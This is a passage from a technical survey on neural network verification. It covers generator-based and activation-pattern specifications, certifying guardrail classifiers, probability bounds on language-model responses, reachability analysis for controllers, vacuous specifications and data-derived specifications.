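No known formula over pixels defines the set of images that contain a pedestrian, but a generator that turns random numbers into images can be used instead, as in the cGAN benchmark. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) proposed using one generator for each class, such as the digit 8, and connecting its output to the classifier. An ordinary specification can then require the classifier to output "8" for every list of numbers within ε of a given list. Their full definition of global robustness requires this condition to hold around at least a proportion 1 − δ of randomly drawn lists.

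They estimated that 10,000 draws would determine this proportion to within about one percentage point. Each draw needed its own proof, which took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so they did not attempt the whole check. Instead, they measured the classifiers' accuracy on unperturbed generated images. Three classifiers, each over 99.7 percent accurate on the MNIST test images, scored about 99 percent on images from an ordinary generator, but only about 93 percent when the generator's training images included rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

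The result of such a check therefore depends on which images the generator has learned to produce, and some of these may have no correct label. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, 96 were recognisable as the intended digit.

### Activation patterns

Another substitute describes inputs by an activation pattern, which lists ReLUs that must be active and ReLUs that must be inactive. In the running example, the pattern "the second ReLU is inactive" describes the triangle where x2 is at least x1. The inputs that follow a pattern form a polytope if the pattern fixes every ReLU. If it leaves some free, the set is larger and generally not convex, but a verifier can still handle it by adding constraints on hidden values.

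Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, derived a pattern of ReLU states for each MNIST digit. The pattern for 1 includes each ReLU that was active for at least 99 percent of that digit's training images, or inactive for at least 99 percent. They proved that the network classifies every input that follows this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the digit's 1,135 test images, or 84 percent, while small boxes around the training images covered none of the test images. The patterns for the other digits cover between 71 and 82 percent of their test images. No input can follow the patterns of two digits.

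Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That seems too strong, because the pattern comes from the network it is supposed to check. If the network classified narrow 7s as 1s, those 7s could follow the pattern for 1, and the proof would still succeed. The proof shows only that the network always outputs "1" when its ReLUs behave as they usually do for a 1.

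Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with l_∞ balls. They took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples and added the pattern to the pre-condition. The verifier then proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. The original counterexamples still exist, but they do not follow the pattern, so they are no longer in X. A deployed system that relies on such a proof would have to check whether each input follows the pattern and treat those that do not as unverified.

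Shorter patterns cover more inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove ReLUs from a pattern as long as the proof still succeeds. They tested this on the inputs for which an ACAS Xu network advises a weak left turn in a head-on encounter:

| Pre-condition | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
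| Pattern from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary ReLUs removed | 32.43% |

Even the best pattern leaves two thirds of the region without a proof.

### Boxes around harmful text

A text classifier turns a prompt into a list of numbers before deciding how to label it, and a verifier can use a box in the space of these lists as the pre-condition. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a language model. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and collected each one's internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts. They drew boxes around these representations and asked whether the classifier would flag every point inside.

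They verified only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum w·x + b and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid. The sigmoid never decreases, so the lowest score in a box comes from the lowest weighted sum:

the sum over i of min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i), plus b

where l_i and u_i are the box's limits in coordinate i. For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and let the coordinates run from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 1. The lowest sum is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 is met throughout the box. Kezins and colleagues rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly. Rotating the weights in the same way keeps the formula exact.

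Every box failed, whether one box covered all the points or several covered separate clusters. The single boxes were certain to fail because some of the toxic texts inside them had scores of 0.07 or lower, far below every threshold. Even if the Llama classifier's single box had passed, the result would have meant little, because that box contained only 23 percent of the toxic texts held back for testing.

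They then replaced the boxes with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the points. The mixtures give the probability that a toxic representation drawn from them scores above the threshold.

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Lower threshold that catches every toxic test text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

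The BERT figure rises to 100 percent only because the threshold falls from 0.48 to 0.13. At that setting, the classifier also flags 59 of the 100 harmless test texts. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic test texts, although its certificate is only 80 percent, which suggests that the mixture is a rough model of real toxic text. None of these guarantees covers the layers that turn text into representations. Developers also can't convert a failing point in a box back into a prompt, so they can't see what went wrong.

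### Bounds on a language model's responses

A chatbot can give many different responses to one prompt because it chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a response passes a given check. Its verifier builds a tree of possible responses and, at each step, takes the most probable unresolved sequence. If that sequence is unfinished, the verifier runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, the verifier applies the check.

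Suppose the verifier has found complete responses that pass with a total probability of 0.70 and complete responses that fail with a total of 0.12. The other 0.18 belongs to sequences it has not resolved, so the true probability of passing lies between 0.70 and 0.88. If the developer requires at least 0.9, the verifier can already report the prompt as risky. Such bounds are valid whenever the verifier stops. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order of exploration resolves all sequences above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

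The BEAVER experiments tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The experiments also verified randomly drawn system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. For every model and task, at least 42 percent of such prompts are risky, with 95 percent confidence.

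Neither set in this kind of specification has to be convex. The input set is a single prompt, and the post-condition can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same response. The guarantee depends on that program's accuracy. If a toxicity classifier misses a veiled insult, the verifier counts the insult as a pass. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, most other certificates for language models rely on sampling, so they hold only with a stated level of confidence. They cover topics such as altered prompts, bias, multi-turn conversations and an agent's choice of tools.

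### Safety over many steps

The ACAS Xu rules each cover one decision, but safety depends on a series of them. Reachability analysis therefore follows the whole set of possible states from one decision to the next:

1. Start with the set of states the system could be in.
2. Enclose the network's outputs over that set, using the methods for a single run.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state that those outputs could lead to by the next decision.
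4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state, and repeat.

Each enclosure adds states that cannot occur, and later steps can magnify the error. Suppose the starting set is an upright square in the plane, centered at the origin, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. After eight steps, every state is back where it started. But if a verifier draws a new upright square around the rotated one at each step, the sides grow by about 1.41 times per step and end up 16 times their original length. Verifiers limit this growth by recording how each coordinate depends on the starting state, or by splitting the starting set. A Lyapunov function or a safety certificate avoids the repeated enclosures, but someone has to find one first.

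The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four reachability tools performed on 12 benchmarks in an annual competition. The controllers were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. No tool solved the benchmark in which one spacecraft docks with another. The speed limit there depends on the distance between the two, which makes the constraint nonlinear. After halving the range of starting speeds, JuliaReach did prove that the spacecraft obeys the limit.

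Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it much easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, the tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets.

The VerticalCAS benchmark shows how much a proof can depend on the model of the surroundings. Nine networks advise a pilot every second on whether to climb or descend. An intruding aircraft starts about 130 feet below the pilot's, which is already descending, and the two must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude after each of the next ten seconds. The pilot can follow an instruction with various accelerations. Some tools cannot handle them all, so the organisers allow the simplifying assumption that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft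 closer to the intruder. CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, agreed on every case.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with the other. The rule is false in that case, since it is meant to hold for every permitted acceleration. At 19.5 feet per second, the proofs cover only the two assumed pilots. A pilot who mixed accelerations might still break the rule, because the choice that brings the aircraft closer now may not be the worst over ten seconds.

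Timing assumptions can also reverse a verdict. In a pendulum-balancing benchmark, the neural network controller normally updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools proved the specification under this assumption. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum does not reach the safe range in time.

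## When a proved specification still misses what was meant

A specification can fit the standard form and hold for every input in X without guaranteeing what its author wanted. Suppose the lender in the running example wants to approve exactly those applicants whose merit, x1, is at least 0.5. The network gives an applicant at (0.6, 0.9) a score of 1.5 and rightly approves. A verifier can prove that the decision stays the same for every input within 0.2 of this point in the l_∞ norm, because the lowest score there is 1.1. But those inputs include (0.45, 0.9), where the merit is too low for approval, so the proof, though correct, guarantees the wrong decision for that applicant.

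### How large the ball should be

The network makes the same decision everywhere in the ball of radius 0.25 around (0.6, 0.9), but the right decision changes just over 0.1 from that point. So for radii between 0.1 and 0.25, this network satisfies the specification, while a network that follows the lender's rule perfectly violates it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call inputs like (0.45, 0.9) invariance-based adversarial examples. The network's decision stays the same for these inputs even though the right answer has changed. The more familiar sensitivity-based examples change the decision but not the right answer.

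They tested how often this happens with MNIST digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test image to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

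| Allowed change | Made by | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 per pixel | program | 21% |
| up to 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| up to 0.4 per pixel | program | 37% |
| up to 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |
| a few pixels by any amount (median 25) | program | 55% |

People had no such trouble with the originals. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images.

One network came with a proof that it classifies 87 percent of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Human labellers gave new labels to 37 of the program's 100 images at that radius. The network gave the original label to 96 of the 100 and agreed with the labellers on only 63, so it probably missed nearly all the changes. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time.

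Training for robustness seems to make this failure more common. On images whose label had changed after alteration at radius 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while five networks designed to resist attacks agreed between 8 and 27 percent. However, these radii are large. At 0.5, a uniformly grey image lies in the ball around every possible image, so no classifier could be both robust and correct. Geng and colleagues note that the largest radius for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05.

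### Choosing a radius from the distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, offer a way to decide whether a radius is reasonable. Data is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest example is then correct for every input less than r from an example, because by the triangle inequality that input is more than r from every other class.

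They measured the smallest l_∞ distance between training images of different classes in four data sets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection.

| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
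| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. The full distance, 2r, is normally three to seven times the usual ε. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) cites this work but applies that range to r. For SVHN, r is only about 1.5 times ε.

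At a radius of 0.3, which would be safe for MNIST by this argument, people gave new labels to 21 percent of the program's images. Both findings can hold because Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the data set, and the altered images are not in it. MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, so the data set omits many odd but readable digits that lie between the classes. The same problem arises in the running example if the lender's records contain only an approved applicant at (0.6, 0.9) and a refused one at (0.2, 0.9). Half the distance between them is 0.2, but the right answer changes at about 0.1. Class separation therefore gives an upper limit for ε, but a radius below that limit may still be unsafe.

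Later work found label changes at a much smaller radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust CIFAR-10 network with the standard ε of 8/255, or about 0.031. The attack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered images, and from the results the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7 to 79.5 percent. The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because the three people were members of the research team. Still, a radius less than a third of the limit from class separation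 seems too large for some images.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. If a distance always put inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers, one could classify any input by picking the nearest labelled example, with only one example needed per class.

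In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) also doubt that anyone can define similarity in general, but they view norm balls more favourably. They regard robustness in a small ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and point out that a second network trained to judge similarity could itself be fooled. This is a good argument for small radii, but it doesn't justify a radius so large that the right answer changes within the ball.

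Researchers often choose the radius ε by convention. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for small parts of a network that provably reproduce its behaviour. It describes the usual trade-off between a small radius, which gives trivial results, and a large one, which admits unrealistic inputs. Its radii come from earlier verification work or from trial and error.

Instead of fixing one ε for every input, researchers can search for each input's own robustness radius, the largest at which the property holds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds up this search by reusing facts from larger balls, since a combination of ReLU states that is impossible in a large ball is also impossible in a smaller one inside it. At (0.6, 0.9) the search would return 0.25. Researchers still have to compare that radius with the distance at which the right answer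 changes, and random noise is a poor guide to that distance. Tramèr and colleagues show that adding imperceptible noise to an ImageNet photograph can change it by the same l_2 distance as replacing the goldfinch in it with a pineapple.

### Inputs between the certified balls

Even with a well-chosen radius, balls around known images leave gaps, as the distances between MNIST images showed earlier. Geng and colleagues call this usual practice "data as specification" and argue that it overfits. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but not the general pattern, and a specification made of balls around those examples similarly covers only inputs close to them.

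They illustrate this with a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set. Its nearest training image has a counterexample at a distance of 0.2, so any provable ball around that training image must have a radius smaller than 0.2. The test image is further from the training image than the counterexample is, so it lies outside any such ball.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticises researchers who judge robustness by sampling points. By the stepping argument, a classifier that uses more than one class has fragile inputs somewhere, and a sample can easily miss them.

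Alberti and colleagues defend local robustness because it is still well defined for images and text, where it is often impractical or impossible to write a rule stating what the output should be. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, adds that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are not in the data set. Both points are compatible with the criticism by Geng and colleagues, since a ball extends the claim only a short way beyond the data.

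Certificates for test images also provide statistical evidence about new ones. Mangal and colleagues distinguish the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifiably from the same share for the whole population the images came from. If the test images are a random sample of 10,000 and the test share is 90 percent, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95 percent confidence that the population share is at least 88.8 percent. They prove that the population share is a lower limit on accuracy when an attacker may move every input by up to ε.

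The theorem assumes that no such move changes the right answer. That assumption failed for the certified MNIST network, which had an 87 percent guarantee but only 12 percent agreement on the handmade images. The statistical argument also requires future inputs to resemble the test set.

A system can get a guarantee for a particular new input by running the verifier when the input arrives and declining to answer if the proof fails. If the proof succeeds, an attacker who moved the input by at most ε cannot have changed the decision, because the original input lies in the ε-ball that the verifier checked, but the decision may still be wrong. Because the verifier has to be fast, Mangal and colleagues recommend training networks to be easy to certify. They cite results from 2021 in which verifiers took up to five minutes per image on a small network not trained this way.

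### Specifications that hold for the wrong reason

Suppose a pre-condition on the unit square requires x1 ≥ 0.8 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5. Since x2 is never negative, the second inequality implies x1 ≤ 0.5, so no input satisfies both. Every network therefore satisfies any specification with this pre-condition. A verifier would prove both that f is at least 5 on this empty set and that f is at most −5.

One wrong sign can produce such a set. If the author meant x1 − x2 ≤ 0.5, the intended set contains points such as (0.8, 0.3), and the claim f ≥ 1.6 is true and informative. If the author wrote x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 instead, the verifier still reports f ≥ 1.6 as proved, so the result doesn't reveal the mistake.

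Hardware engineers call a specification vacuous if it holds only because its interesting part never applies. The standard example is the rule that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, which is true of a system that never makes a request. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues (2001) with identifying the problem and giving an efficient way to detect it. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) includes a passage from Beer and colleagues reporting that about 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that these vacuous passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

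A specification can also be too easy to satisfy even when X contains many inputs. A network that outputs 1.5 everywhere approves every applicant, so it is robust at every input and every radius, it passes the flip test, and its output never decreases as merit rises. Yang and colleagues avoid rewarding such networks by measuring astuteness, which requires a network to give the correct label throughout the ball. A classifier that labels every MNIST image as a 1 is robust on all the test images but astute on only 11 percent of them, the share that are 1s.

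### Checks that an author can run

**Finding a point in X** rules out a proof that holds only because X is empty. If X is a polytope, a linear programme either finds a point or proves that there is none. Another test, which also catches negation errors, is to try to prove a claim known to be false, such as f ≤ −1 in the running example. Any point in X is a counterexample to that claim, so a proof means that X is empty. Random sampling is less reliable, because a set defined by an equation, such as the flip test's pairs with equal merit, has no volume. Counting the real records in X also helps, because X can contain points but no plausible applicant.

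**Networks with known faults can reveal gaps in a specification.** Software researchers test specifications by making small deliberate changes to a program and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. *MutDafny* (2025) does this for programs in Dafny, a language with built-in specifications. On average, the specifications caught 82 percent of the altered programs. Of the 284 uncaught programs the researchers examined, 157 behaved exactly like the originals, but 77 pointed to real weaknesses. One specification allowed a result to contain only elements of the first list that are missing from the second, but didn't require all of them, so an empty list always passed. The specification that accepts the network that approves everyone has the same kind of gap.

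The next table applies this idea to the running example, with three claims that the original network satisfies.

| Network | Output on the square | 0 ≤ f ≤ 2 | f ≥ 1 if x1 ≥ 0.5 | f < 1 if both inputs are at most 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x1 + max(x1, x2) | holds | holds | holds |
| Second ReLU receives x2 − x1 | x2 + max(x1, x2) | holds | fails | holds |
| Second ReLU removed | x1 + x2 | holds | fails | holds |
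| First ReLU receives 2·x1 + x2 | 2·x1 + max(x1, x2) | fails | holds | fails |
| Constant | 1.5 | holds | holds | fails |

The first claim alone accepts a network that swaps the roles of merit and the sensitive attribute, but every altered network violates at least one of the three claims. The original network satisfies all three, but it approves applicants with low merit when x2 is high, so a lender who objects to this needs a further rule. Testing known good networks is also useful, because a specification that rejects one is too strict.

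**Perturbing the bounds**, by tightening the post-condition or enlarging X, eventually produces a counterexample to most useful claims. The claim f ≤ 2 fails when the limit drops to 1.99. With the empty set above, the absurd claim f ≤ −1 remains "proved" as the limit on x1 + x2 rises from 0.5 to 0.79, then fails at 0.8, when (0.8, 0) enters X. A verdict that never changes suggests that the specification is vacuous. If a tiny adjustment changes the verdict, the result depends on the exact limits, which the author should be able to justify.

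*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) replaces one part of a formula with "false" and checks whether the formula still holds. In the rule "f ≤ 2 or x1 ≥ 0.5", replacing the second part leaves "f ≤ 2", which is still true on the whole square. The condition on x1 is therefore redundant, and whoever wrote the rule may have meant something else.

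These checks depend on the verifier working correctly. Kaulen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose specifications are all false, some with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports any of them as proved probably has a bug.

### Deriving specifications from data

Several groups have tried to generate specifications automatically, since writing them by hand is slow and leaves most of the input space without a rule. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on labelled data. The tree splits the inputs on one coordinate at a time, so each final region is a box, which AutoSpec uses as a pre-condition. The post-condition is the most common label in the box for a classification task, or the interval within one standard deviation of the mean for a numerical output.

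AutoSpec discards boxes that contain no data, which removes one source of vacuous specifications. It also discards post-conditions that allow too much. A classification rule must name exactly one class, and in the experiments an output interval could span at most 20 percent of the full range.

Jin and colleagues score a set of specifications on separate data. Precision is the share of covered records whose true output satisfies the specifications that cover them. Recall falls as more records lie outside every box. The F1 score combines precision and recall. The next table compares AutoSpec with hand-written rules and with two simpler ways of forming boxes, a regular grid and clustering.

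| Task | Inputs | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network throughput | 4 | hand-written | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Network throughput | 4 | grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| Network throughput | 4 | AutoSpec | 71.9% | almost 100% | 83.6% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | clustering | 89.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | AutoSpec | almost 100% | 100% | almost 100% |
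| Radio beam selection | 4,096 | clustering | 38.1% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| Radio beam selection | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% | 60.4% |

AutoSpec covers far more throughput records than the hand-written rules, but its rules are wrong more often. A network that satisfied all of them would be wrong on 28 percent of the covered records. For beam selection, the figure would be 57 percent. The F1 score treats missing coverage and false rules as similar faults, but for verification a false rule seems worse, because a developer might retrain a correct network to obey it.

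AutoSpec also gives each specification a statistical guarantee, but this guarantee is weaker than it looks. AutoSpec counts an error only when a record is inside the box and breaks the rule, then divides the number of errors by the number of records in the whole data set. If a box contains 10 of 50,000 records and its rule is wrong for all 10, the measured accuracy is still 99.98 percent, and AutoSpec would certify at least 99.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. This explains how 99.6 percent of the clustering method's beam rules could meet their guarantees when precision was only 38 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but AutoSpec uses the same records to create and certify the rule.

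*SpecRL* (2026) trains a language model to write specifications for ordinary programs and scores each specification by the share of deliberately wrong outputs it rejects. This score measures whether a specification would catch a faulty program, which AutoSpec's precision and recall do not measure. SpecTRA derives network specifications from algorithms that people designed for the same task. Jin and colleagues object that new tasks may have no such algorithm.

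Learning a specification from the kind of data that trained the network is circular. Suppose the lender's past staff approved everyone with x2 = 1. A decision tree trained on their decisions would produce the rule "if x2 = 1, approve", and a network trained on the same decisions would probably satisfy it. If so, the network could be proved correct against a specification that encodes the staff's bias.

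Jin and colleagues reply that human experts also learn their rules from past observations, and that those rules can be wrong or incomplete. They acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false specifications, and suggest keeping only those with a high probability of being correct. That filter would remove rules that fit the data badly, but it would keep the lender's biased rule, which fits perfectly. An expert can also use knowledge not in the records, such as a law against considering x2.

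The reply is stronger where the network and the tree generalise differently. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to predict throughput, using the same data set from which the specifications were derived, and a verifier still found violations. In one, the past four measurements rose steadily, but the network predicted a sharp fall. The network had not simply copied this error from the data, so the specification could expose it. The verifier would have missed an error that both the network and the tree had learned from the data.
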